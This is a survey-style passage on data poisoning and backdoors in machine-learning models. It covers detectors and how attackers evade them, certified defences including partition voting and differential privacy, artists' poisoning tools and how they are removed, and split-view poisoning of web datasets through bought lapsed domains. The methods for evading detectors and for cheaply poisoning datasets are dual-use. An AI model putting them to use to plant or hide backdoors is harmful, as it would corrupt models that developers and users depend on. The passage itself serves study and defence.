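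*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on small synthetic training sets that stand in for much larger ones. SPECTRE separated poisoned images from clean ones in some cases, but on one image dataset its accuracy never exceeded 50%, even though it was given the class to examine. Synthetic sets like these are unusual, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to ordinary training data.

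All of these detectors need the training data. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) needs only the finished network and some correctly labelled images. For each possible label, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign that label to images from all the other classes. Making the network label every image "bird" normally requires a large change. If the network has a backdoor for "bird", the trigger already does this, so the smallest patch for that label can be no larger than the trigger. The method flags any label whose patch is unusually small compared with the rest.

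The reconstructed patch may differ from the real trigger, but the defender can use it to find and remove the units that respond to the trigger, or to train the network to ignore it. A network with 1,000 labels needs 1,000 searches, but it doesn't need to be fully retrained. The method assumes that the trigger is small, that it works on images from every other class, and that most labels have no backdoor. Wang and colleagues recognised that an attacker might evade the method by making the trigger work only on images from certain classes, and they proposed a modified search for that case.

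### Making the poison overlap with clean data

The detectors based on representations work only if poisoned and clean examples of the same class form distinguishable groups inside the network, an assumption researchers call latent separability. Attackers responded by trying to make the groups overlap.

Tan and Shokri (2019) did this in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* by adding a term to the network's training objective that penalises any difference between its representations of triggered and ordinary inputs. The network learns to respond to the trigger while keeping the two sets of representations as similar as possible. In the worked example, this would push the aeroplanes' value of 5 down towards the birds' value of 0. They targeted overlap in general rather than one detector's formula, so that a defender could not detect the backdoor simply by switching to another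 way of separating the groups.

Tan and Shokri's attack is model poisoning, which an outsider who only supplies images cannot carry out. It is a serious problem for someone who buys or downloads a finished network, but it doesn't show that a developer's own data filter will fail.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, confirmed that poisoned and clean examples separate in the network's latent space under a wide range of existing attacks, which helps to explain the detectors' good results. They then made the two overlap by changing only the poisoned data. Some of the images they added carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. The trigger alone therefore no longer determines the label, so the network cannot give it such a strong, separate signal. They also varied the trigger between training images, which makes the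 poisoned examples less alike.

This attacker only has to add images and labels to the data set, and needs no access to the training code, the parameters or the objective. The defender can train the network from scratch and still get representations that the detectors cannot separate well. Correctly labelled images with the trigger also weaken the backdoor, so Qi and colleagues used the varied triggers partly to keep the attack success rate high.

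The attack still requires control of labels, and most of the experiments in this dispute used small images and known network designs. But the attack did show that separation was only a feature of the attacks tried so far, and that researchers could avoid it once they knew defenders were looking for it.

### Can any detector always work?

Two theoretical arguments go further and claim that some backdoors are impossible to detect. They apply in different circumstances.

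In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) assume that the trainer is malicious. One of their constructions uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer adds a hidden check that changes the network's output only when the input contains a valid signature. A user who can only submit inputs and see the outputs cannot find the backdoor without breaking the signature scheme.

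Another construction works even if the user can inspect the architecture, the parameters and the training data. It applies only to learning algorithms that first generate random features of the input and then fit a model to them. The malicious trainer uses the agreed algorithm and data, but replaces the random numbers with others that look random and conceal a backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible. This is a strong result against buying a network and inspecting it afterwards. It applies much less to data poisoning, because someone who plants images on the web controls neither the random numbers used in training nor the network's parameters. It also doesn't rule out removing a backdoor without detecting it first, which is the subject of *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024).

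Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, offers a proof that an attacker who works only through labels cannot achieve this kind of secrecy. If an attacker can train a network on labelled examples until it follows a secret rule for which inputs count as triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and recover a good approximation of the rule. If the rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn from examples, the attacker cannot install it this way either. In tests on four language models, as a learnable secret rule became easier to install, it also became easier to recover. For a rule designed to be unlearnable, neither installation nor recovery rose above chance.

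The proof requires the defender to have labelled examples of the trigger, which a developer lacks before an attack is discovered. Kaneko says the result concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. The proof also requires the poisoned inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor must later work. That appears to exclude attacks such as Turner and colleagues', which alter the training images but use ordinary marked images afterwards. The paper is a recent preprint, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

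The other argument for impossibility does not rely on cryptography. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj et al., 2023) argues that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature unless the defender assumes something about the data or the attack. Suppose 2% of the photographs labelled "cat" show a red tag on a collar, and no other photographs do. A network may well learn that a red tag means "cat". An attacker could have added the tags, or the photographs could have come from a shelter that puts red tags on its cats. The data set could be identical in both cases, so analysing it alone cannot determine which happened.

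Natural features can behave much like backdoors. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes such features in networks that nobody had attacked. Activation clustering could not distinguish sets that included images with these features from clean sets, and it rated many of the clean sets as more suspicious.

Khaddaj and colleagues' argument covers data poisoned by an outsider, which makes it more relevant here than the cryptographic one. Its conclusion is weaker, however, because it rules out only detectors that use no information from outside the data set. A defender often has some, such as a trusted sample, a record of who supplied each photograph, or a good reason to expect a small trigger. Latent separability and small triggers are both assumptions that come from outside the data set, and Khaddaj and colleagues note that an attacker who knows that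 a detector relies on separability can design an attack that violates it. A developer may also not need to know whether the red tag was malicious, since a network that calls anything with a red tag a cat has a fault worth fixing either way.

### Detectors still in use

Researchers still use some of these detectors despite known ways to evade them, partly because many attackers may not bother to adapt. The clearest example is the spectral signature, which *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies to models trained on computer code. The attacks it examined succeeded every time with only 1% of the training data poisoned. Other researchers have tried the same family of detectors on language-model training data.

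Neural Cleanse remains a standard reference for testing finished networks. Li and colleagues list it alongside the spectral signature among the established defences in their 2026 survey, and *DeBackdoor* (2025) and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) also cite it. Neural Cleanse's search over labels doesn't transfer directly to language models, which have no short list of possible answers, so scanners for those models have had to look for triggers in other ways.

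## Training methods that guarantee a limit on the damage, 2017–2025

Because attackers kept finding ways past detectors, some researchers switched from detecting poisoned examples to limiting their effect. If no small group of examples can change a model's answer, the developer doesn't need to know which examples are poisoned.

### Trimmed losses and Sever

Robust statistics is the study of estimates that a minority of bad values cannot move far, such as the median. One way to apply it to training is to minimise a trimmed loss. A developer who expects at most a share $\alpha$ of the $n$ examples to be poisoned looks for the model that best fits the remaining share, whichever examples those turn out to be:

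$$\min_{\theta}\;\min_{|S|=(1-\alpha)n}\;\sum_{i\in S}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

In practice, the program trains a model, sets aside the examples the model fits worst, retrains on the rest, and repeats. This works well against wrong labels that contradict the other data. Like the earlier filters that discard badly fitted examples, it does little against poison that the model fits easily.

Sever, which Diakonikolas and colleagues published in 2019, filters training examples by their gradients. An example's gradient gives the direction and strength of its pull on the model's parameters. These pulls cancel out at the end of ordinary training, so if 1% of the examples are holding the model away from where the other 99% would put it, each of them must pull about 99 times as hard, on average, as each of the others pulls back. Sever finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, discards the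 examples with the largest components in that direction, and retrains. The calculation is almost the same as for the spectral signature, but it uses each example's effect on training, which an attacker cannot make small without also weakening the attack.

Sever comes with a proof that, if the clean data meets certain statistical conditions, the trained model will perform nearly as well on average as one trained only on clean data. An attack on one particular photograph could still succeed without violating this guarantee.

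### Deep Partition Aggregation

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) offered a guarantee for each prediction, with no assumptions about the clean data. The method divides the training examples into $k$ separate parts, trains a model on each part, and takes a vote among the models. Each example influences only one model, so one poisoned example can change at most one vote.

A hash function, a fixed calculation on an example's content, determines which part of the training data the example goes into. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values and took the remainder after dividing by $k$, the number of parts. If they had dealt the examples out in order, an attacker could have inserted one near the start of the list and moved every later example into a different part. Training also has to be repeatable, so they sorted the examples within each part and fixed the random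 numbers used in training.

Suppose 50 models vote on a photograph of a road sign. 31 vote for "stop", 12 for "speed limit" and 7 for other signs. An attacker gains most by turning a "stop" vote into a "speed limit" vote, which narrows the gap of 19 by two. After nine such changes "stop" still wins by 22 to 21, but a tenth would reverse the result. The prediction therefore has a certificate of 9. In general, if the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the certificate is

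$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}\right\rfloor$$

or slightly less when the rule for breaking ties favours the runner-up. It can never exceed $k/2$. Inserting or deleting an example counts as one change. Altering an existing example counts as two, because the old version disappears from one part and the new one may end up in another.

The certificate makes no assumption about how the poison works. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it also covers backdoors, because the vote on an image with a trigger has a certificate like the vote on any other image.

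Certified accuracy at a given amount of poison is the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly and whose certificate covers that amount. The last column below gives the number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy falls to 50%.

| Training data | Models | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
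| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | 1,000 | 23% | 45% | None |
| 39,209 road signs | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| 39,209 road signs | 100 | 36% | 56% | 4 |

Digits are so simple that a model trained on 20 examples is right half the time, and voting corrects most of the mistakes. On the harder tasks, adding models weakened the guarantee, because models trained on so little data rarely agreed. The CIFAR-10 guarantee falls well short of covering known attacks: Turner and colleagues planted backdoors with 75 images, and no vote among 50 models could certify a prediction against that many changes.

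The certificates are pessimistic, however. They assume that one poisoned example gives the attacker complete control of a model trained on 1,000 examples, and that the attacker can aim all the allowed poisoned examples at each test image separately. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reduced some of this pessimism with Finite Aggregation, which uses each example in several models in a controlled way and gets larger certificates.

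Levine and Feizi obtained much better results when they assumed that an attacker could change only the labels. Each model could then learn general visual features from all the images and take labels only from its own part of the data, so dividing the data reduced accuracy much less. On CIFAR-10, a vote among 1,000 such models was 89% accurate and tolerated 392 wrong labels.

### Why the arithmetic is hard on language models

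The attack in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) used 250 poisoned documents. To tolerate that many, the most popular answer must lead the next by about 500 votes, so 500 models would be enough only if they all agreed. If 70% of the models typically chose the most popular answer and 10% the next, the developer would need about 830 models.

If a corpus of 260 billion tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model reads) were divided equally among 500 models, each would train on about 0.5 billion. By a common rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with about 26 million parameters, whereas the whole corpus would support one with 13 billion. The largest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had 1.5 billion. A vote among the 500 small models would correct some of their individual mistakes,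 but it could not supply abilities that none of them had learned.

Rare knowledge is a problem even with larger models. If a fact appears in only 100 documents, at most 100 of the 500 models will have seen it, and the others will probably outvote them. The certificate itself also rules out some knowledge, because the defence cannot distinguish obscure facts from poison. It guarantees that removing any 250 documents would leave the answer unchanged, so no certified answer can depend on 250 documents or fewer.

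Training need not take more computation in total, because the 500 models together read the corpus only once, but answering a question means running all of them. Developers with very large corpora are better placed, since 13 trillion tokens split 500 ways still leaves 26 billion for each model. But an attacker who can write 2,500 documents instead of 250 cancels that advantage.

New methods may not improve much on partition voting. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least $n$ examples to learn, no defence can tolerate more than about $N/n$ poisoned examples in a training set of $N$. If this is right, partition voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as its models learn from as few examples as possible. It remains a conjecture, and a constant factor of 10 would still leave room for large practical improvements.

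### Certificates for fine-tuning

Training a separate model on each part of the data takes less computation in post-training, where every model can start from the same pretrained one. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) divided 50,000 examples of choosing the right software tool for a request into 500 parts, and fine-tuned a copy of a billion-parameter language model on each. This took under two hours on one graphics processor.

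For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the vote choose a different tool. The maximum with 500 models is 250, so the models were nearly unanimous. They chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker give no figure for a single model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so this comparison doesn't show how dividing the data affected accuracy. The median also appears to include wrong answers, which can have large certificates too. Running the 500 models one after another increased the time per answer from 0.3 to 150 seconds, though running them in parallel on more hardware would avoid the delay.

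Longer answers are harder to certify because each token depends on the tokens before it. In a second experiment, 20 models learned from human preferences between answers. The guarantee that poisoning would not change an answer covered only about the first six tokens with one poisoned example, and less than one token on average with nine examples. Guarantees against a specific harmful answer covered more, about 20 tokens with one poisoned example and eight or nine tokens with nine examples.

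Ghitu and Wicker also tested voting against a real attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than any of these certificates covers. Voting reduced the highest attack success rate from 49% to 6%. Some of this improvement may have come from shorter training, since each of the 20 voting models was trained for 250 steps and the single comparison model for 5,000.

All of these guarantees assume that the pretrained model is clean. A backdoor planted during pretraining would be in every copy, so when triggered, the copies would all vote for the attacker's chosen output.

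Other researchers have tried to strengthen the certificates themselves. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) train each model on a random sample of the data and add random noise to the images to mask small malicious alterations. In one test on telling handwritten 1s from 7s, certified accuracy stayed above 45% with 2% of the data poisoned, whereas an earlier method that used noise without sampling could certify nothing beyond 0.5%. However, a classifier that always answered "1" would be right about half the time, regardless of poisoning. In a test on all ten digits, the benefit nearly disappeared when the attacker was allowed to alter each image twice as much. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for the digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, and they name the amount of computation as a limitation.

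A single model can also be certified. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) bounds what training could produce from any permitted version of the data, and suggests combining this with voting. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) claims the first general method for certifying ordinary training exactly, without missing a possible attack or rejecting a safe model. Such exact calculations are usually practical only for small problems.

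### Differential privacy as a defence

Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one example by limiting how much that example can affect the model. The second limit is also useful against poison. Let $M(D)$ be the model that a randomised training procedure produces from data $D$. The procedure is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example, and any set $S$ of possible models,

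$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Here $S$ could be all the models that contain a certain backdoor. If $\epsilon$ is small, one poisoned example can hardly change the probability of getting such a model. The usual method shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed length, then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients at each step.

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) applies this guarantee to an attacker who changes several examples. Changing $k$ examples amounts to making $k$ single-example changes, each of which can multiply the probability by another factor of $e^\epsilon$. The combined factor is $e^{k\epsilon}$, so the guarantee weakens exponentially as $k$ grows. The paper uses an expected cost to measure the model's distance from a malicious target. With $\epsilon=0.1$, an attacker must poison at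 least 7 examples to halve that cost. By the same formula, reducing it a thousandfold takes at least 70, only ten times as many.

Their experiments confirmed that the protection weakens as more examples are poisoned. Poisoning 10 of 317 examples had little effect, but poisoning 100 of 1,598 wine samples made a model rate a poor wine highly. The attacks still did less damage than the theory allows, either because the bound is too pessimistic or because better attacks exist. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) has since used a more exact analysis to obtain stronger certificates in tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

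Google tried differential privacy on a full pretraining run. Its report *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model with a guarantee of $\epsilon\le 2.0$ and $\delta\le 1.1\times10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The training data contained 13 trillion tokens. Larger batches make the added noise less harmful, so each step used about 518,000 sequences, spread over 2,048 specialised chips. Over 100,000 steps, that comes to about 53 trillion tokens processed.

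The purpose was privacy, and when Google tested about a million training samples, it could not get the model to reproduce any of them. As a guarantee against poisoning, however, $\epsilon=2$ is weak. Suppose clean training would produce a model with a certain harmful behaviour once in a million runs. One poisoned sequence could raise that to at most about 7 in a million, and five to about 2%. With seven, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The training mixture included some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each copy separately. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a successful attack with a single poisoned document, though an actual attack would probably need far more.

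Training with differential privacy made VaultGemma much less capable. It scored 11% on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of similar size trained without differential privacy. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, it scored 39%, compared with 61% for Gemma 3 1B and 48% for the largest GPT-2. Google says private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier.

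Part of the gap probably has other causes, since VaultGemma used Gemma 2's data and older training recipe. But the large loss on factual questions is to be expected from a method that limits the influence of individual passages, for the same reason that partition voting struggles with rare facts. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in the factual accuracy of the models' writing. VaultGemma averaged 43% on AI topics and 40% on science, compared with 52% and 50% for Gemma 3 1B.

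### Federated learning

In federated learning, many phones or organisations train on their own data and send only their proposed model changes, called updates, to a central server that averages them. A dishonest participant can send any update, so one extreme value could ruin a plain average. Krum, a rule published in 2017, measures how far each update is from its nearest neighbours and uses only the one with the smallest total distance.

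*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch et al., 2019) showed how to get past such rules. Honest updates vary because participants have different data. Attackers who work together can all submit the same small shift, well within this normal variation. Krum may even favour their updates because they are so close to one another, as the nearest-neighbour filter did with clustered spam. The small shifts add up over many rounds.

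Shejwalkar and colleagues (2022) questioned whether attackers could control 20% of participants in practice, since in a service with ten million phones they would have to compromise two million. Simple defences, such as limiting the size of each update, worked well against the much smaller shares the researchers considered realistic. That is reassuring for large federated services, but it doesn't apply to models trained on web data if a fixed number of documents is enough to poison them.

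## Artists and protesters who poison what they publish, 2020–2026

Since 2020, some people have poisoned training data for reasons other than committing fraud or sabotaging a product. They alter their own photographs, artwork or writing before publishing it, so that any company that collects the material without permission gets a worse model. Researchers still call the person who alters the pictures the attacker and the company the defender, even when the company is invading somebody's privacy.

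### What the tools do to a picture

Researchers at the University of Chicago released Fawkes in July 2020 to protect people from facial recognition. A facial recognition system typically converts each photograph it has collected into a representation, then identifies a new face by finding the closest match. Fawkes slightly alters a person's photographs before they go online, so that their representations are far from those of unaltered ones. A later, unaltered photograph, such as one from a security camera, should then match somebody else. Fawkes had been downloaded 500,000 times by April 2021, according to *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021). LowKey, a similar tool, appeared in January 2021.

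Unlearnable examples, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2021, have a broader purpose, to make a set of pictures useless for training. If $\delta_i$ is a small change to picture $x_i$ with label $y_i$, the method looks for

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\delta_i}\;\ell(\theta;\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

Both minimisations lower the training loss. The model can predict each label from the added pattern without learning much about the picture itself, so it does badly on unaltered pictures, which lack the pattern. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) describes a different kind of alteration that worked better on faces, cutting a model's accuracy on the people it protected to 8%, half the accuracy left by unlearnable examples.

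Glaze, which the Chicago group published in 2023, is meant to stop forgers from copying an artist's style by fine-tuning an image generator on a few of the artist's pictures. It alters the pictures so that the generator represents them as if they were in another style, though people see almost no difference. It works best when the artist has protected most of the pictures a forger uses.

Nightshade, from the same group, is meant to damage the underlying generator for everyone who uses it. This is harder, because a few poisoned pictures have to outweigh a large number of ordinary ones.

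### Nightshade's experiment

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nightshade* that the total number of training pictures matters less than it seems, because someone who wants to stop a generator from drawing dogs has to compete only with the pictures related to dogs. In a public collection of 600 million captioned images, they found that over 92% of concepts each appeared in fewer than 240,000 captions.

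The simplest way to poison an image generator is to publish pictures of cats with captions about dogs. This took 500 to 1,000 pictures, and an automatic check of captions against pictures caught 89% of them. Nightshade instead alters a real picture of a dog so that the generator's representation of it resembles that of a cat, while the caption still matches what a person sees. Clean-label attacks on classifiers worked in much the same way. Shan and colleagues made the poisoned examples resemble one another so that they all push the model in the same direction, whereas ordinary pictures vary so much that their effects partly cancel out.

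"Nightshade" tested its attack on one model trained from scratch on a million images and three existing models updated with 100,000 new ones. With 50 poisoned images in the training data, 70–80% of generated images no longer showed the requested concept. That share rose to more than 84% with 200 poisoned images, compared with less than 8% for clean models. A model poisoned on "dog" also had trouble generating "puppy" and "husky".

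When the researchers poisoned 250 concepts in one model with 100 images each, its pictures of unrelated subjects got worse too. A score for how well pictures matched their prompts fell from 0.33 to 0.24, where random noise scores 0.20. However, the 25,000 poisoned images were added to an update of 100,000 clean ones, so they made up a fifth of the data, far more than protesters could expect to contribute to a commercial collection.

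The small number of poisoned images needed to corrupt a single concept also depends on the size of the training run. The model trained from scratch required, on average, poisoned images equal to about 2% of the clean images related to the concept. Each concept had about 2,260 related clean images, so 45 poisoned ones would be enough. The existing models had originally been trained on about 986,000 related images per concept. If the 2% held at that scale, poisoning one concept from the start would take about 20,000 images. Shan and colleagues avoided this by poisoning only a later, much smaller update, which is realistic because developers often update their models. They did not test a deployed service.

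### Why the trainer can wait

In the earlier formula for the contest, the attacker chose the poison after the defender had chosen a procedure. People who poison their own pictures have to move first. Let $\mathcal{A}_t$ be the set of training procedures available at time $t$. The contest then becomes

$$\max_{|P|\le k}\;\min_{A\in\mathcal{A}_t}\;L\big(A(C\cup P)\big)$$

With the same procedures available, this value is at most what it would be if the attacker moved last. Once the poison $P$ is online, the minimum can fall but not rise as researchers invent new procedures and $\mathcal{A}_t$ grows.

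Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argued that a photograph altered to defeat facial recognition has to fool every future model, while those models only have to cope with the alterations already in it. They concluded that there would be no arms race, because an improved tool protects only new photographs, and the trainer can ignore those and use the old ones. Faces change slowly enough that a system trained on photographs of someone at 20 can recognise them at 30.

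The researchers tested the argument on more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. In each test they protected all of one celebrity's training photographs, and they averaged the results over 20 celebrities. Fawkes and LowKey raised a standard model's error rate on the protected person from 8% to between 55% and 77%.

A trainer who knows about the tools can run them on other people's photographs and teach the model to represent the altered and unaltered versions of each one similarly. This lowered the error rate for protected people to the same level as everyone else's. A separate detector found 99.8% of the altered photographs, and 99.8% of the photographs it flagged were altered.

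Other trainers can wait for a model that the protection doesn't fool. The version of Fawkes released in April 2021 caused a 100% error rate in the model it was designed to fool, but failed against MagFace, a model published a month earlier. LowKey fooled MagFace, but caused an error rate of only 16% in a model based on OpenAI's CLIP. Switching to the new version of Fawkes didn't help people who had used the first one. When half of a person's photographs had the old protection and half had the new, the model that the new version targeted made errors only 6% of the time.

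These data sets were small and tidy, which probably helped the trainer. But the celebrities protected every photograph, which few people could do in practice, and even one unprotected photograph considerably weakened the protection. A trainer can also use only photographs from before 2020. The argument is hard to answer for faces, which people need to protect for decades.

### Removing protection from artwork

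Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They took 18 protected pictures by each of ten artists, cleaned them with ordinary image-processing software, and fine-tuned an image generator on them. Crowd workers then compared the resulting imitations with ones based on unprotected pictures. If the protection no longer had any effect, workers would prefer the imitations based on cleaned pictures 50% of the time. With the best cleaning method, which adds a little noise and then enlarges the picture, the median preference for these imitations was above 40% for all three tools.

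Glaze did badly even when nobody tried to remove it. Artists cannot control which fine-tuning program a forger uses, and with a different but widely used one, people preferred the imitations based on protected pictures 30% of the time. Glaze's own evaluation had implied at most 10%.

The study has some weaknesses. Ten artists is a small sample, and the protection worked much better for some than for others. The judges were not artists, because most of the artists the researchers approached were reluctant to take part. Hönig and colleagues reply that ordinary people are the ones who might buy the imitations.

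Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) tested Nightshade in *LightShed*. According to the University of Cambridge, where Foerster is a PhD student, LightShed first detects whether a picture contains a known kind of poison. It then learns what the alteration looks like from publicly available poisoned pictures, and finally removes it. It detected Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy. At that rate it would make 200,000 mistakes on a billion pictures, but a trainer can tolerate losing or slightly damaging that many.

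The prospects for protection have probably worsened since then. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that general-purpose image-editing models can defeat such protections, and that the threat is likely to grow as those models improve. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had predicted this, since the trainer benefits from progress unrelated to poisoning.

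### The toolmakers' replies

Shan and colleagues argue that Nightshade can help artists without beating every countermeasure. At present, artists can only ask companies not to use their work, and can't reliably find out whether a company has complied. If poison makes unlicensed pictures risky enough, companies may prefer to pay for licences. Any filter has to check millions or billions of pictures, and a company that misses the poison may have to go back to an older model. Even a perfect filter would help artists if companies used it to discard their pictures.

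This last point is a good answer to detectors, but not to LightShed, which makes the pictures usable again. The argument about cost is plausible, but Hönig and colleagues cleaned pictures with existing tools, so the cost may not deter companies much. Altering pictures also takes artists time and can make the published work look slightly worse. Nightshade took 94 seconds per picture on one graphics card, or about 2.6 hours for 100 pictures.

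Developers can also update their tools. After Hönig and colleagues warned them, Glaze's developers released version 2.1, which protects against the methods in the study. An update helps artists more than it helps people hiding their faces, because artists keep producing new work and can change their style. But it cannot protect pictures that forgers have already downloaded.

### When the last move comes too late

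Being able to respond after poisoned images are published helps the trainer only if it responds before training or can retrain cheaply. In the facial recognition experiments, the trainer could cheaply replace the model and recalculate the representations of the stored photographs. Poison is harder to remove from an image generator because the training pictures shape its parameters. When Shan and colleagues continued training a poisoned model on 200,000 clean images, the attack still succeeded 84% of the time. The developer would have to retrain from an earlier version, and training the first version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, cost about $600,000. The benefit of responding last therefore depends partly on how often a large developer retrains anyway.

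The trainer may also not know that there is any poison to remove. Waiting for a better model doesn't require knowing this, but the next model may not resist the poison. Cleaning and adaptive training both require examples of poisoned pictures. These are easy to get when the tool is public, but a detector trained on one tool's pictures doesn't always recognise another's. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a detector trained on Fawkes caught 99.8% of LowKey's pictures, while one trained on LowKey caught only 44% of Fawkes's.

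Artists can deter companies only by making the poison known, which also helps the companies prepare for it. Someone who covertly places poison on other people's pages has no reason to announce it, so the last-mover argument is much less reassuring in that case.

### Poisoning text as a protest

In January 2026, protesters launched Poison Fountain, a project to poison the text that AI companies collect from the web. A source told The Register that its members work for large American AI companies, and Futurism repeated the claim. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) explains that the organisers ask website owners to link to pages of incorrect information, in the hope that crawlers will collect the pages and models trained on them will be less accurate.

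The Register's report, as quoted in *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, traces the idea to 2025 research in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model. Making a model worse at everything is a different goal and may take far more text. Developers also discard most of the data they collect, and they can use samples of the poison from a public campaign to build a filter.

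These are the organisers' hopes, not measured effects on a deployed model. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a wider movement with similar aims but gives no example of a commercial model that the movement has damaged. It also warns that specialised systems in hospitals and banks may be easier to poison than the chatbots the protesters dislike, because these systems often use narrower data and fewer security checks.

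Some apparent successes may not involve training at all. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published a page of invented claims about himself and found leading chatbots repeating them within 24 hours. At that speed, the chatbots probably got the claims from a web search while answering.

The evidence for TextCloak, which Zhao, Ma and colleagues published in July 2026, is more precise but comes only from the laboratory. TextCloak adapts unlearnable examples to language models, for people who want their text to be read but not used for fine-tuning. The researchers found that lowering the training loss, as the method for images does, wasn't enough, because a language model has already learned so much in pretraining. Instead, they trained one language model to rewrite questions and rewarded it when a second model, fine-tuned on the rewritten questions, did worse on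 ordinary ones. They reduced the reward if the rewriting changed the meaning too much or made the text less natural.

This lowered the average score of a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B across six sets of questions from 69.4% to 51.7%. The drop ranged from 4 percentage points on competition mathematics to 54 on school science. Adding clean questions from similar sources hardly helped the trainer, even when only 20% of the data was protected. The most effective countermeasure was adversarial training, which teaches a model to tolerate small changes to its input.

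The experiments used at most 1,200 training examples per subject and did not include pretraining, so they don't show that TextCloak would protect an ordinary web page from a company building a new model. The largest effect was on school science, where the model's score fell from 79% before fine-tuning to 38% after. A developer who tested the model would easily notice the drop and would probably stop using the data, which is what the owner of the text wanted.

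## Poison on the public web and the turn to data provenance, 2023–2026

Poison Fountain's organisers cannot ensure that crawlers collect their pages or that developers keep them. Most earlier research avoided this difficulty by assuming that the attacker could already alter the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could be sure of getting poison into a particular dataset, both of which depend on timing.

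### Pages that change after a dataset lists them

Large image datasets are often too big, or too legally risky, to distribute as files. LAION-400M consists of about 408 million captions, each with the web address of a picture. Anyone training on it has to download the pictures, perhaps years after the maintainers saw them, and whoever controls an address by then decides what it delivers. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that uses this gap "split-view poisoning", because the maintainer and the trainer see different content at the same address.

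An attacker can gain control of pictures in a dataset without breaking into anything, by registering domain names that website owners have let lapse. In 2022, lapsed domains accounted for 0.7% of the pictures in LAION-400M. At July 2023 prices, control of 0.01% of LAION-400M (roughly 41,000 pictures) or the similar COYO-700M (roughly 75,000) would have cost about $60 a year. Older datasets are more exposed, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its pictures for under $1,000.

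An attacker who buys a domain controls the pictures but not the captions. To test whether that was enough, the researchers chose 1,000 pictures (0.00025% of the dataset) that had suitable captions and were hosted on domains costing at most $1,000 in total. They replaced these pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model that matches pictures with text. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time, and made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as obscene more than 90% of the time.

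Split-view poisoning affects only people who download a dataset after the attacker has taken over the domains. Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each of ten datasets and recorded the requests they received, without serving any poison. They counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. The true number is probably higher, because they ignored any visitor who requested less than 90% of the images they controlled in a dataset.

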